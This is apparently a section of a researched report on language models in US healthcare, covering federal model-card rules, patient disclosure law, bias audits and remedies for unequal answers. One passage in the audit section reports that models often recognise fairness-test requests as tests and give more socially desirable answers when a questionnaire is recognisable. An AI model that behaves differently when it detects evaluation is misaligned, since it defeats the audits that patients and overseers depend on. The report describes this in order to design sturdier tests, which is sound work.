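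The compulsory entries were also less strict than they look. In its guide for developers, ONC (2024) said it did not require a specific measure of fairness or a minimum result. Developers certified their own compliance by a formal declaration, and ONC had no test procedure to check it. Checks matter because sellers sometimes exaggerate. The California Department of Justice cites a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products.

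Developers were also allowed to state that a language model's training data did not include variables such as race, language or social circumstances if the model took only free text as input. This may be true of the separate data fields in a medical record, but free text often contains such information. A note can mention that a patient is homeless or needs an interpreter, and the audits described earlier found that such details can change a model's advice. A hospital could easily misread the developer's statement to mean that the model had learned nothing about patients' identities.

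### Would a card have exposed the 2019 error?

The California Department of Justice argues for keeping model cards by citing Obermeyer and colleagues' study, in which software underestimated Black patients' needs because it predicted costs instead of illness.

A card could have helped, because it must describe the value a tool outputs. An accurate description would have been "predicted cost next year", and a careful reader might have asked whether cost was a good measure of need.

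The fairness entries could have given false reassurance. The software predicted costs with about equal accuracy for Black and White patients, so its developer could have chosen that measure and reported that the software was fair. Finding the problem required comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score. A useful card would therefore report fairness for the decision the hospital makes with the tool.

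### Did HTI-1 cover draft replies and scribes?

HTI-1 probably covered both, but only when the company that made the certified record software supplied them. ONC (2024) wrote in the rule that language models were within its scope if they supported decisions. Its examples of tools that would likely qualify included software that drafts clinical notes and helps decide what to document, as many ambient scribes do. Another example was a model that routes messages by learning who answered similar ones in the past.

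ONC's examples did not include draft replies to patients, but the same reasoning seems to apply, since a draft recommends what a nurse or doctor should tell the patient. ONC also refused to exempt low-risk or administrative tools. However, ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains that each developer decided whether its own product met the definition. ONC did not rule on particular products, so two companies could have reached different conclusions about similar drafting tools.

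| Tool | Did the developer have to complete a card? |
|---|---|
| Scribe included in certified record software | Probably |
| Message-routing model included in it, trained on past responses | Probably |
| Draft-reply tool included in it | Probably, but ONC gave no such example |
| Scribe that a hospital buys separately from another company | No |
| Sorting model that a hospital builds itself | No |
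| ChatGPT used by a patient at home | No |

The record company had to complete a card for another firm's tool only if it offered that tool as part of its own certified product. For other tools, even those whose output appeared in the patient's record, its software only had to give hospitals a place to enter the information themselves. The same AI scribe could therefore come with a card at one hospital and without one at another, depending on how each had bought it.

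### Why the government is ending the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model cards, and it announced its final decision on 26 October 2026 in the HTI-5 rule. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule drops 14 certification criteria and revises seven. The criterion that contained the model cards remains in a reduced form. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that HTI-5 removes the 31 attributes and the duty to manage risks.

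Most of HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The requirement to provide the cards ends on the same date, according to Nonalgorithmic, so developers still have to provide them in early December 2026.

Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for the final decision:

- Clinicians rarely opened the cards during care.
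- The cost of compliance discouraged investment.
- The safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in care.

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the requirement. Some objected that the cards were mainly for hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety, not for clinicians treating patients. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

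The objection about who reads the cards is a good one. A nurse with a full inbox has no reason to study a model's training data before editing each draft, but a purchasing committee needs to study it only once, and again if the model changes. HTI-1 let hospitals restrict access to a small group of staff, so low use by clinicians is little evidence of whether the cards worked.

ONC's argument about other regulators conflicts with its own earlier position. When commenters on HTI-1 asked it to exclude tools the FDA already regulates, ONC refused because the two agencies had separate powers and purposes. Nonalgorithmic also points out that many tools in medical records fall outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, the anti-discrimination rule is the remaining federal safeguard.

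Removing the cards will save developers money, but it is unclear how much, because the government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of HTI-5, argues that easier certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. More choice would help a hospital whose current tool fails some of its patients, as long as the hospital can find out which alternatives are better.

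### California's objection and the developers' view

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to the health department in February 2026 asking it to keep the cards. His office, the California Department of Justice, had been asking hospitals about racial and ethnic bias in their decision tools since August 2022. It reports that many hospitals relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was unbiased and knew little about how it worked. Some had removed race or identifying details from their data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

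The letter answers four arguments in ONC's proposal. ONC said that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the cards, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. California replied that providers had told its investigators they wanted clear information from software companies. It also argued that the government should improve the cards if they were hard to use.

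ONC also said no published research showed that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI. The letter cites no such research, but it does cite signs of demand for transparency, including a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents called transparency important, and support was particularly high for tests of bias in real use. The coalition also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

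California's evidence shows that hospitals lacked information and wanted more, but not that the federal cards met this need. The state's inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory. The coalition surveyed its own members' opinions, and members who say transparency is important might still use a tool whose card reveals problems.

ONC's evidence is also weak. ONC proposed removing the cards less than a year after they became compulsory, which left little time for research. Hospitals had no duty to publish records of who opened the cards, so the lack of public evidence does not show that nobody did. Neither side has reported how often purchasing committees used the cards or identified a case in which one changed a purchase.

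The third argument ONC reported came from developers of certified software, who called it unacceptable that other technology companies selling similar tools had no such duty. Their objection was reasonable, because a hospital needs the same information about an AI scribe whoever sells it. California replied that ONC should not lower its standards to match the least regulated companies. Extending the duty to every company would treat developers equally and give hospitals more information, but it would probably require another law, because ONC's certification programme covers only certified software.

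The fourth argument was that removing the cards would encourage innovation by reducing developers' costs. California answered that sharing test results can speed up development and increase trust in good products. Neither side offered data on how the cards affected new tools.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of medical-record software, said on the day of the announcement that it was still evaluating HTI-5 but was pleased that ONC had adopted several recommendations from the association and others. Its short statement does not mention model cards. Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and Uncertainty in the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule* describes concerns the association raised about the decision-support rules soon after HTI-1 appeared, including that these rules had the earliest compliance deadline.

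### What can hospitals do without the federal cards?

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their contracts and ask for them again whenever the model changes. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody with the expertise to interpret the attributes. HTI-1 at least gave every customer of a certified developer a right to the same information.

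If well-funded hospitals can demand test results and others can't, the difference could contribute to inequity, because patients at the poorer hospitals would be more likely to get a tool that nobody has checked for them. This is a prediction, since the federal requirement has not yet ended.

Hospitals still have a duty to look for tools that use characteristics such as race or sex. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the cards as helping with this, and urged clinicians to tell their software company, "show me the source attributes!"

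### Telling patients that a model wrote the text

California's Assembly Bill 3030, passed in 2024, took effect on 1 January 2025. It applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a person. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about administrative matters such as appointments and bills don't need a notice.

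The law also exempts any message that a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed. This exemption covers most replies drafted by a model, because a nurse or doctor normally checks them before sending. Patients may therefore never learn that a model wrote most of a message signed by their doctor. The law doesn't apply when patients consult ChatGPT on their own, because no clinic is communicating with them.

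The exemption is reasonable in that a clinician who checks a message takes responsibility for it, and patients might start to ignore a notice that appeared on every edited draft. But it assumes that the clinician's review is effective. If a California doctor who reads no Spanish approved a reply from a Spanish drafting tool like the one in Miami, it is doubtful whether this would count as review, and the patient would have good reason to want the notice.

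Exemption from the notice doesn't remove other legal duties. In a 2025 advisory, California's attorney general warned that using AI to draft patient notes or messages containing false information, including racial stereotypes, could break state law.

### How do patients react to disclosure?

People tend to trust the same advice less when they believe AI was involved. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis et al., 2024) reports two online experiments in which a total of 2,280 people read identical medical advice attributed to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor using AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic under either AI label. In the second experiment, they were also less willing to follow it.

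*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, a 2025 study of portal messages at Duke Health, found a smaller effect. Joanna Cavalier and colleagues surveyed more than 1,400 members of a patient panel. On a five-point scale, participants were about 0.3 points more satisfied with replies drafted by AI than with those written by people. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by about 0.1 points. Volunteers on a hospital panel may be more trusting than other patients, and all the messages were hypothetical.

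Lower trust protects patients only if it makes them doubt wrong answers more than correct ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies contain a serious error, and a notice makes patients disregard one reply in ten regardless of its quality. They would avoid 5 errors and ignore 95 correct replies. Both studies measured people's opinions of the messages, not whether disclosure helped them spot mistakes.

The main results of both studies are also averages, so they can't show whether a notice affects some groups more than others. Related research suggests it might. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Christopher Robertson and colleagues asked people to choose between a human doctor and an AI system for a diagnosis. Respondents split almost evenly overall, but after adjustment for other factors, Black respondents chose AI less often and Native American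 respondents chose it more often.

That study tested a choice between AI and a doctor, not a notice on a message. But if Black patients also react more strongly to notices, they would be more likely to disregard both good and bad advice. Including an easy way to reach a nurse in the notice would reduce this risk, because a doubtful patient could check the answer instead of ignoring it. AB 3030 requires contact instructions, but it can't guarantee that someone answers promptly.

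People may still have a right to know who wrote to them, even if being told does nothing for their health. A patient might reasonably object if they later learned that a model had written a doctor's seemingly personal condolences. This argument for disclosure is based on honesty, whether or not disclosure narrows gaps in care.

### Publishing results by group

Publishing results would address amplification more directly than a model card or a notice, because results can show what happened to patients after a clinic adopted a tool. Under HTI-1, the public could see only a summary of how a developer managed risks, and only users chosen by the hospital could see the fairness results. Voluntary publication has also been limited, and none of the six scribe evaluations that Ekstrom examined reported results by language and demographic group.

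Nonalgorithmic reports that a campaign group obtained records through a lawsuit about another use of AI, Medicare's six-state trial of software for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. The records show that the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Some of the reversals may not have been errors, since software can be designed to pass uncertain cases to a person. The figures also don't compare groups of patients, so a much lower approval rate for one group could have gone unnoticed.

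A hospital that uses a tool to sort portal messages could publish how often patients get a reply from the intended clinician, by race and preferred language, before and after it starts using the tool. It could also publish the same figures from similar clinics that don't use the tool. For small groups, the hospital would need to combine several months of data to protect patients' privacy and limit the effect of chance on the results.

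## Can bias audits find unequal treatment?

Bias audits can find large differences in how a tool treats patients but often miss small ones. Two reasonable audits of the same model can also produce different results about which group is worse off. US regulations require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use in care, but don't require an audit.

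A bias audit tests whether a system works differently for different groups, and is used as a condition of deployment or a check on it. Most of the identity tests described earlier were research on models outside any clinic, so no hospital had a tool to change in response. An audit protects patients only if it tests the tool they encounter and someone with authority over that tool acts on a bad result.

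### Who tests what, and when?

| Who runs the audit | What they can test well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model before any hospital buys it | Has a product to sell, and may not know each hospital's instructions or patients |
| The hospital | The tool with the hospital's own instructions and records | May lack staff, and may have few patients in some groups |
| Outside researchers | Any model they can get access to | Often can't reach the product that clinics use |

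A hospital should run its audit before launch and repeat it whenever the model or the instructions change. At Emory, both changed in 2026.

In a 2025 perspective article in NEJM AI, Chen and Alsentzer argue that existing audit methods have important gaps when applied to language models in medicine. They propose guidelines for categorising and detecting bias, and illustrate them with software that drafts replies to patients' messages and with mental health chatbots, both of which are already in use.

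These two systems need different tests. For draft replies, a hospital could run past messages through a test copy of its inbox software under different patient identities and compare the full text of the drafts. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, the study of nursing care plans, recommends counting the topics in each text and having clinicians rate its quality. The hospital would then need to repeat the comparison on the replies clinicians sent, since their edits can remove or add differences.

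A mental health chatbot's replies usually reach the patient without a clinician checking each one. The conversation may also last for dozens of turns, and a difference could emerge slowly. Goel and colleagues tested single replies and found that models gave crisis contacts at almost equal rates but explained people's distress differently. Their test could not show whether an immigrant who objected to such an explanation would then get a better one.

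### Questions written to provoke biased answers

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier approach, developed mainly by researchers at Google. They assembled 4,619 adversarial questions, which are designed to make a model fail. Some contained a false assumption about a group. Others concerned tropical diseases or health disparities in the US, and one set was based on mistakes the model had already made. The collection also included pairs of questions that differed only in the person's identity or circumstances.

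The team worked with equity experts and doctors to define six kinds of bias that raters should look for:

- The answer is wrong for some groups.
- It leaves out some groups' experiences.
- It uses stereotypes.
- It explains a disparity without mentioning causes outside people's control.
- It accepts a biased assumption in the question.
- It could lead to some people getting less information or care.

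Counterfactual audits, which change the patient's identity and compare the model's answers, would miss several kinds of bias. In one example, an answer about incontinence discusses only women who have given birth. If the model gives this answer whoever asks, the audit finds no difference, but the answer is still inadequate for men and for women who have not given birth.

Doctors, health equity experts and members of the public produced 17,099 ratings, mostly of answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. The equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of answers to the adversarial questions and 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. An audit using only ordinary questions would have needed many more of them to produce the same number of reports of bias.

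The amount of bias reported also depended on who rated the answers. On 240 questions, some ordinary and some adversarial, doctors reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. A hospital that asked only its doctors to check a chatbot's answers might therefore miss problems that other reviewers would notice. Across the full adversarial collection, however, doctors reported bias slightly more often than the experts (14.1% against 12.6%). There was no independent measure of which answers were biased, so a higher rate doesn't prove that a group of raters is right.

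When raters compared two answers to the same question, they usually saw no difference in bias. When they did, they more often judged Med-PaLM 2's answer less biased than the other, including when a physician had written the other answer. Comparing the model with physicians is useful because a model's biased answer may still be better than what the patient would otherwise have read.

The rates of bias on adversarial questions don't measure how often patients get biased answers, since few patients ask questions designed to cause errors. Pfohl and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach can't establish whether using a system makes health outcomes fairer. Because the questions are public, developers of later models may have included them in training data, which would make those models look better than they are.

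### Name, label or dialect?

To test a model for racial bias, an auditor has to choose a cue that signals race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether this choice changes the result. They gave three models 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries or the law. The health prompts described a symptom, such as unexplained weight loss, and asked whether to see a doctor. The right answer never depended on race or gender.

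The researchers signalled that the user was Black or White through a stated label, a first name, an earlier conversation with a real user from that group, or dialect. For dialect, a model rewrote the prompts in African American English and a native speaker reviewed the rewrites. The comparison prompts were in standard English.

Different cues for the same group often led to different conclusions. In eight of nine combinations of model and type of advice, Black users appeared to do better than White users with at least one cue and worse with another, and chance was an unlikely explanation. An audit using only one cue disagreed with the majority of cues about which group did better in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

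These percentages are rates of disagreement, which may differ from rates of error. The majority of cues could be wrong, or each cue could be right about a different situation. Many of the gaps were also close to zero, especially with names, and with so many prompts even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. An auditor might reasonably ignore a reversal from slightly above zero to slightly below.

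Models often failed to identify the group that a cue was meant to signal. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race from prompts with cues for a Black user, it answered "Black" much more often for some cues than for others.

| Cue | Share of prompts for which GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user |
|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.3% |
| First name | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
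| Dialect | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% |

An audit that uses names and finds no difference may show only that the model rarely connected the names with race. The result is still useful if a clinic's software gives the model patients' names but not their race, because the effect of names is then what matters to those patients.

Cues also differ in ways unrelated to identity. Earlier conversations raised the reading level of prompts and dialect lowered it, and reading level was associated with the advice in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it showed the largest differences between dialect and standard English of the three models. A patient who writes in dialect could therefore get different advice even if the model's output does not suggest that it has identified the patient's race.

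Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users provide and reporting the result for each separately. This seems right for clinics too, because good results for names could raise an average across cues and hide a problem affecting patients who write in dialect.

### When the format changes the result

A model can rate patients one at a time, make a yes-or-no decision about each, or rank several against each other. A study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them separately but penalised some of them when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) later tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

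In one audit, five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, received 40,726 requests. The requests used 12 invented profiles for each of the three areas, and only the person's name changed. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking. In standard units, this effect (0.094) was about twice the largest effect of race (0.049), but the difference could be due to chance, so the paper's statement that results reflect an audit's construction "more than demographic bias" is a little too strong. If software shows a model several patients' messages at once, the hospital could still shuffle them so that no one gains from being first.

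Some audits are also too easy to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked models to rank four profiles that differed only in name, every model ranked them as equal every time. When asked what such a request was for, the models said 89% of the time that it was a test of fairness or bias. But they also gave ties when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference, only that this format can't reveal one.

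The researchers mixed profiles of different quality and rotated the names among them to make the test less obvious. Models answering in their own words then described the request as a bias test only 2% of the time. Recognising a test can also affect models' answers to health questions. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, presenting a standard questionnaire in a recognisable form made models' answers more socially desirable in 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire.

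Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether their method could detect known bias by adding artificial disparities of various sizes to the triage rankings. The method estimated a disparity of 0.50 places at 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Every hospital audit should include a check like this, because a test that misses a disparity known to be there can't be trusted when it finds none.

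The researchers also caught an error of their own. When they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring cases, Black applicants appeared to be at a disadvantage of 0.32. But they had attached the names associated with Black and White applicants to different applications. Once the applications matched, the disadvantage shrank to 0.01.

### Testing the product and not just the model

Researchers usually send prompts straight to a model, but a clinic's tool adds instructions, details from the medical record and sometimes filters on the output. Tonneau and colleagues therefore warn that their results for GPT-5.2 may not match what users see in OpenAI's own products. Young and Matthews found large differences between configurations in their pain audit and advise testing each configuration that a clinic deploys.

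Changing a patient's identity in a record is difficult because their name, sex, preferred language, insurance and old notes may all reveal it. Changing only the name can produce a record that contradicts itself, and the model may respond to the contradiction. This may have happened in the French triage study, where researchers changed the wording but not the sex field. Auditors therefore have to change every detail that reveals identity together, while keeping the medical facts the same.

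Auditors also have to decide how to handle details that reflect both a patient's social circumstances and their medical needs. For example, a note about missed appointments may reflect a lack of transport and also be medically important. Removing the note from one version of the record would make the audit unrealistic, but leaving it in both would hide any harm it causes to the group whose records mention missed appointments more often. It is probably best to run both tests and report the results separately.

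### How many cases does an audit need?

Real messages from small groups of patients accumulate slowly. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its drafting tool leaves out a needed warning more often for Somali-speaking patients than for English-speaking ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the clinic needs approximately

drafts per group = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

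Here *a* and *b* are the true shares of drafts that lack the warning in the two groups, and 7.85 is the multiplier for 80% power and a 5% significance level. If the shares are 5% and 8%, the audit needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,060 drafts per group. The last column of the table assumes that Somali-speaking patients send 20 relevant messages a month.

| Drafts lacking the warning, English | Drafts lacking the warning, Somali | Drafts needed per group | Time to collect them |
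|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 140 | 7 months |
| 5% | 8% | 1,060 | 4 years and 5 months |
| 5% | 6% | 8,160 | 34 years |

Adding more English drafts helps only a little. Even with an unlimited number, the clinic would need about 640 Somali drafts to detect the difference between 5% and 8%. The clinic would probably replace the model before collecting that many.

A clinic that stopped at 100 drafts per group would have about a one-in-seven chance of detecting that difference. If it found 8 missing warnings in the drafts for Somali speakers and 5 in the other group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 percentage points worse for Somali speakers to 4 points better. Reporting "no significant difference" would be accurate but far too reassuring. The clinic should decide before the audit how large a gap it will tolerate, and publish the interval afterward.

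Counterfactual audits partly avoid this problem, because auditors can create as many versions of a message as they need. But the number of different cases still limits what an audit can show. Running 12 cases a thousand times each gives precise results for those 12, but the results may not hold for other cases. Invented versions also can't replace real messages from Somali-speaking patients. Hospitals that use the same tool could combine their data, although differences in the instructions they give it would make the results harder to interpret.

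### What US law requires

The main federal rule is 45 CFR 92.210, part of the regulations under Section 1557, the ban on discrimination in health programmes. It applies to healthcare providers that receive federal money, including any that accept Medicare payments, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities, § 92.210*, an unofficial copy of the text, contains three requirements:

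1. A provider must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
2. It must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" any of those characteristics.
3. It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

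The first requirement took effect in July 2024 and the other two on 1 May 2025. All three apply to the provider that uses a tool, not to a developer that only sells one.

A model that judges urgency or recommends treatment would normally count as a decision support tool, and one that drafts replies containing medical advice probably would too. Software unrelated to clinical decisions, such as scheduling or automated coding, falls outside the definition, according to *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a guide from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. A model that sends refill requests to one inbox and messages about symptoms to another could be hard to classify.

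The Office for Civil Rights at the US health department (HHS) enforces the rule. Its letter to providers, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), suggests ways to comply. Providers could ask sellers about a tool's inputs, read published research, or test whether the output changes with a patient's race or sex. To reduce a risk, they could train staff, let them override the tool, or audit its performance in real use. The letter does not require any particular one of these steps, and the office expects more from a large hospital than from a small practice. McDermott adds that the office does not specify how often a provider must assess a tool.

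In January 2026, the HHS Office for Civil Rights disavowed several older documents, but not the letter on AI, in *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026).

The duty to look for risky tools fits language models poorly. It covers tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic. A field for race or sex clearly counts, but it is much less clear whether a name, a dialect or a remark in a free-text note does. DLA Piper points out that the rule does not directly address implicit bias. The software in the 2019 study did not use race, so a search for tools that do would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination could still apply in such cases, but someone would first have to discover the problem.

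The list of protected characteristics also omits homelessness and income, which were among the details that changed models' advice most. A psychiatric history might count as a disability, depending on the patient. A hospital could therefore comply fully with the rule without ever testing how homelessness affects a model's advice.

### What changed in 2026

On 22 October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 regulations. According to a notice HHS published in the Federal Register in June 2026, the court voided these provisions only to the extent that they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 was not among them. HHS confirmed that the rest of the regulations remain in force and said it would continue to enforce protections based on race, colour, national origin, age, disability and other aspects of sex.

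But the ruling makes federal enforcement under this rule unlikely if an audit finds that a hospital's tool gave transgender patients worse advice because of their gender identity. The rule would still cover worse advice given because of a patient's race.

In July 2026, HHS also stopped treating unequal results alone as a violation of Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national origin. It did so without the usual period for public comment, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the law's ban on intentional discrimination and encouraged organisations to make decisions based on race to avoid investigation. It will still consider statistical disparities along with other evidence of intent.

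This change makes audit results weaker evidence under Title VI, because an audit measures what a tool does and can't show what a hospital intended. A hospital that found a large disparity and kept using the tool unchanged might find it harder to defend itself, since it could no longer say it didn't know. It is unclear how much the change will affect enforcement of § 92.210, which belongs to a different set of regulations.

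State law may fill part of the gap. The attorneys general of 14 states, including California and New York, maintain in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that their states' laws still cover practices that look neutral but cause unjustified harm to a group. The same biased tool could therefore be easier to challenge in one state than in another.

These laws give hospitals mixed incentives. A hospital that audits its tools may create evidence against itself. But deliberately avoiding an audit is also risky because, according to the 2025 letter, the office may consider, among other factors, whether a provider has a process for evaluating its tools. Regulators could strengthen the incentive to audit by treating hospitals more leniently if they find a problem themselves, publish it and fix it.

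### Do audits lead to action?

There is little sign so far that the federal duty has led to enforcement over decision tools. HHS lists press releases from the Office for Civil Rights for the three months to late July 2026. They cover matters such as ransomware and web accessibility, and none announces a case about a decision tool. The list doesn't cover the whole period since the duty began, and the office may have unannounced investigations. The office does use Section 1557 in other areas. HHS (2026) announced in September that it had found violations in admissions at Duke's medical school.

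Hospitals appear to want help evaluating AI tools. California's inquiry found that many relied on sellers' assurances that the tools were unbiased. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that when HHS asked for comments on its plans for AI, the healthcare sector's requests included support with such evaluations.

Findings of bias have sometimes changed medical practice. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the New York City health department has worked with local health systems to revise algorithms and remove bias, but the article does not establish that any were language models. An older example in the 2025 letter is an equation that estimated kidney function differently for Black patients and led to fewer specialist referrals. Hospitals can replace it with a version that does not use race.

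A language model has no single race term for a hospital to delete, so it is less obvious how to respond when an audit finds unequal treatment. The hospital could change the model's instructions, buy a different model, or switch the tool off for the group it serves badly. Switching it off could also harm that group. If the tool halves the wait for a reply and the hospital switches it off only for Somali-speaking patients, those patients will avoid its errors but wait twice as long as everyone else. A hospital should therefore plan and pay for an alternative, such as extra interpreter time, before the audit begins.

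## Can the model or its input be changed to reduce the differences?

Some changes help, but none of the methods tested has worked for every model, and several made things worse. The most effective method had a model rewrite the patient's account in clinical language before answering. This halved a large gap in accuracy but added invented details. Telling a model to ignore identity helped some models, did little for others and made some less consistent.

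| Method | What changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore identity | A sentence or two in the prompt | Hospital or software company |
| Removing identity | Software deletes details such as name and sex before the model gets the text | Hospital or software company |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The prompt asks for written reasoning before the answer | Hospital or software company |
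| Rewriting the account | The model restates the patient's message as a clinical summary, then answers from the summary | Hospital or software company |
| Further training | Examples of better and worse answers adjust the numbers inside the model | Usually the developer |

For years, researchers mostly measured bias and rarely tried to reduce it. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024. Only seven tested a remedy, and six of those reported smaller disparities. However, the reviewers found few figures on how well the remedies worked and warned that studies without positive results are less likely to be published. Four of the seven studies changed the prompt. The other three adjusted versions of BERT, an older kind of model that mainly classifies text and does not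 write replies.

### Levelling down

A gap can close because the better-served group does worse, which is known as levelling down. If a model diagnoses 65% of one group and 55% of another correctly, and a change brings both to 55%, the gap has gone but no patient is better off. The arithmetic hides this:

reduction in gap = (gain for the worse-served group) − (gain for the better-served group)

A remedy can narrow the gap between groups by making results worse for the better-served group, which looks like progress if only the gap is reported. Anyone testing a remedy therefore has to report the result for each group as well as the gap.

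### The same illness in three voices

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) compared several remedies on 1,000 cases from US medical licensing exams. A Google model retold each case in three voices. The clinical voice resembles a doctor's notes. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient describes the illness along with worries about money and work. In the cultural voice, the patient talks about family and tradition and uses metaphors for the body. An automated check confirmed that every retelling kept the original facts, and three doctors who reviewed 300 retellings found no facts missing or altered.

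Twelve open models then answered the exam questions. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% for the cultural voice. On average, accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower for the two patient voices than for the clinical voice, which meant 26% more wrong answers. The drop occurred in every model and did not appear smaller in the larger ones, although even the largest was far smaller than today's leading commercial models.

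A model wrote these imitations of patients. They were over twice as long as the clinical version, often contained extra medical details, and were generated at a more random setting. Singh and colleagues therefore don't claim that voice alone caused the penalty, but length and added details did not explain it in their analysis. In 84 cases, the socioeconomic version happened to include the entire original case, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than for the clinical voice. The result fits the MIT finding that tone and typos can change a model's advice.

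In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become irritable and rude to customers over eight months, lost track of his finances and begun to forget the names of objects. He has accused a customer of witchcraft but has no hallucinations. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a dementia that affects behaviour and language. Most of the wrong answers were Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations.

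| Voice | How the text rules out hallucinations | Correct when answering directly | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | He "denies" them | 8 of 11 models | 9 of 11 |
| Socioeconomic | "I ain't seeing things" | 2 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Cultural | "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" | 2 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the models treated the phantoms as a symptom, but this can't be the whole explanation. Eight models also chose Lewy body dementia for the socioeconomic version, which doesn't mention phantoms, contains a plain denial of hallucinations, and ends with the original exam text.

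### Which remedies helped patients?

The next table gives average accuracy for the 11 models that could produce usable rewrites. For the fixed form, the model filled in a list of fields, such as symptoms and medications, and then used that list instead of the patient's account.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's wording | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
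| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction and reasoning together | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewriting | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

The instruction alone narrowed the gap almost entirely by reducing accuracy where it had been higher, and accuracy for the patient voices barely changed. The fixed form halved the gap but made answers worse for everyone. Adding more reasoning steps and medical calculators to the form lowered accuracy again.

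Rewriting also halved the gap, mostly by improving answers for the patient voices. The instruction and reasoning together removed only about a fifth of the gap, but accuracy for the patient voices was practically the same with both methods (58.6% for rewriting and 58.7% for the combination). Rewriting left a smaller gap only because accuracy for the clinical voice was three points lower than with the combination. A hospital that looked only at the gap would choose rewriting, even though it was no better for the patient voices and worse for the clinical one. Nobody has yet reported what happens when a model rewrites the account and then reasons step by step.

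Some of the benefit of rewriting came from the test design. Many of the patient versions had changed the wording of the exam question, but after rewriting, the models received the original wording. Rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points in cases where both patient versions already contained the original wording, and by 5.6 points in the others.

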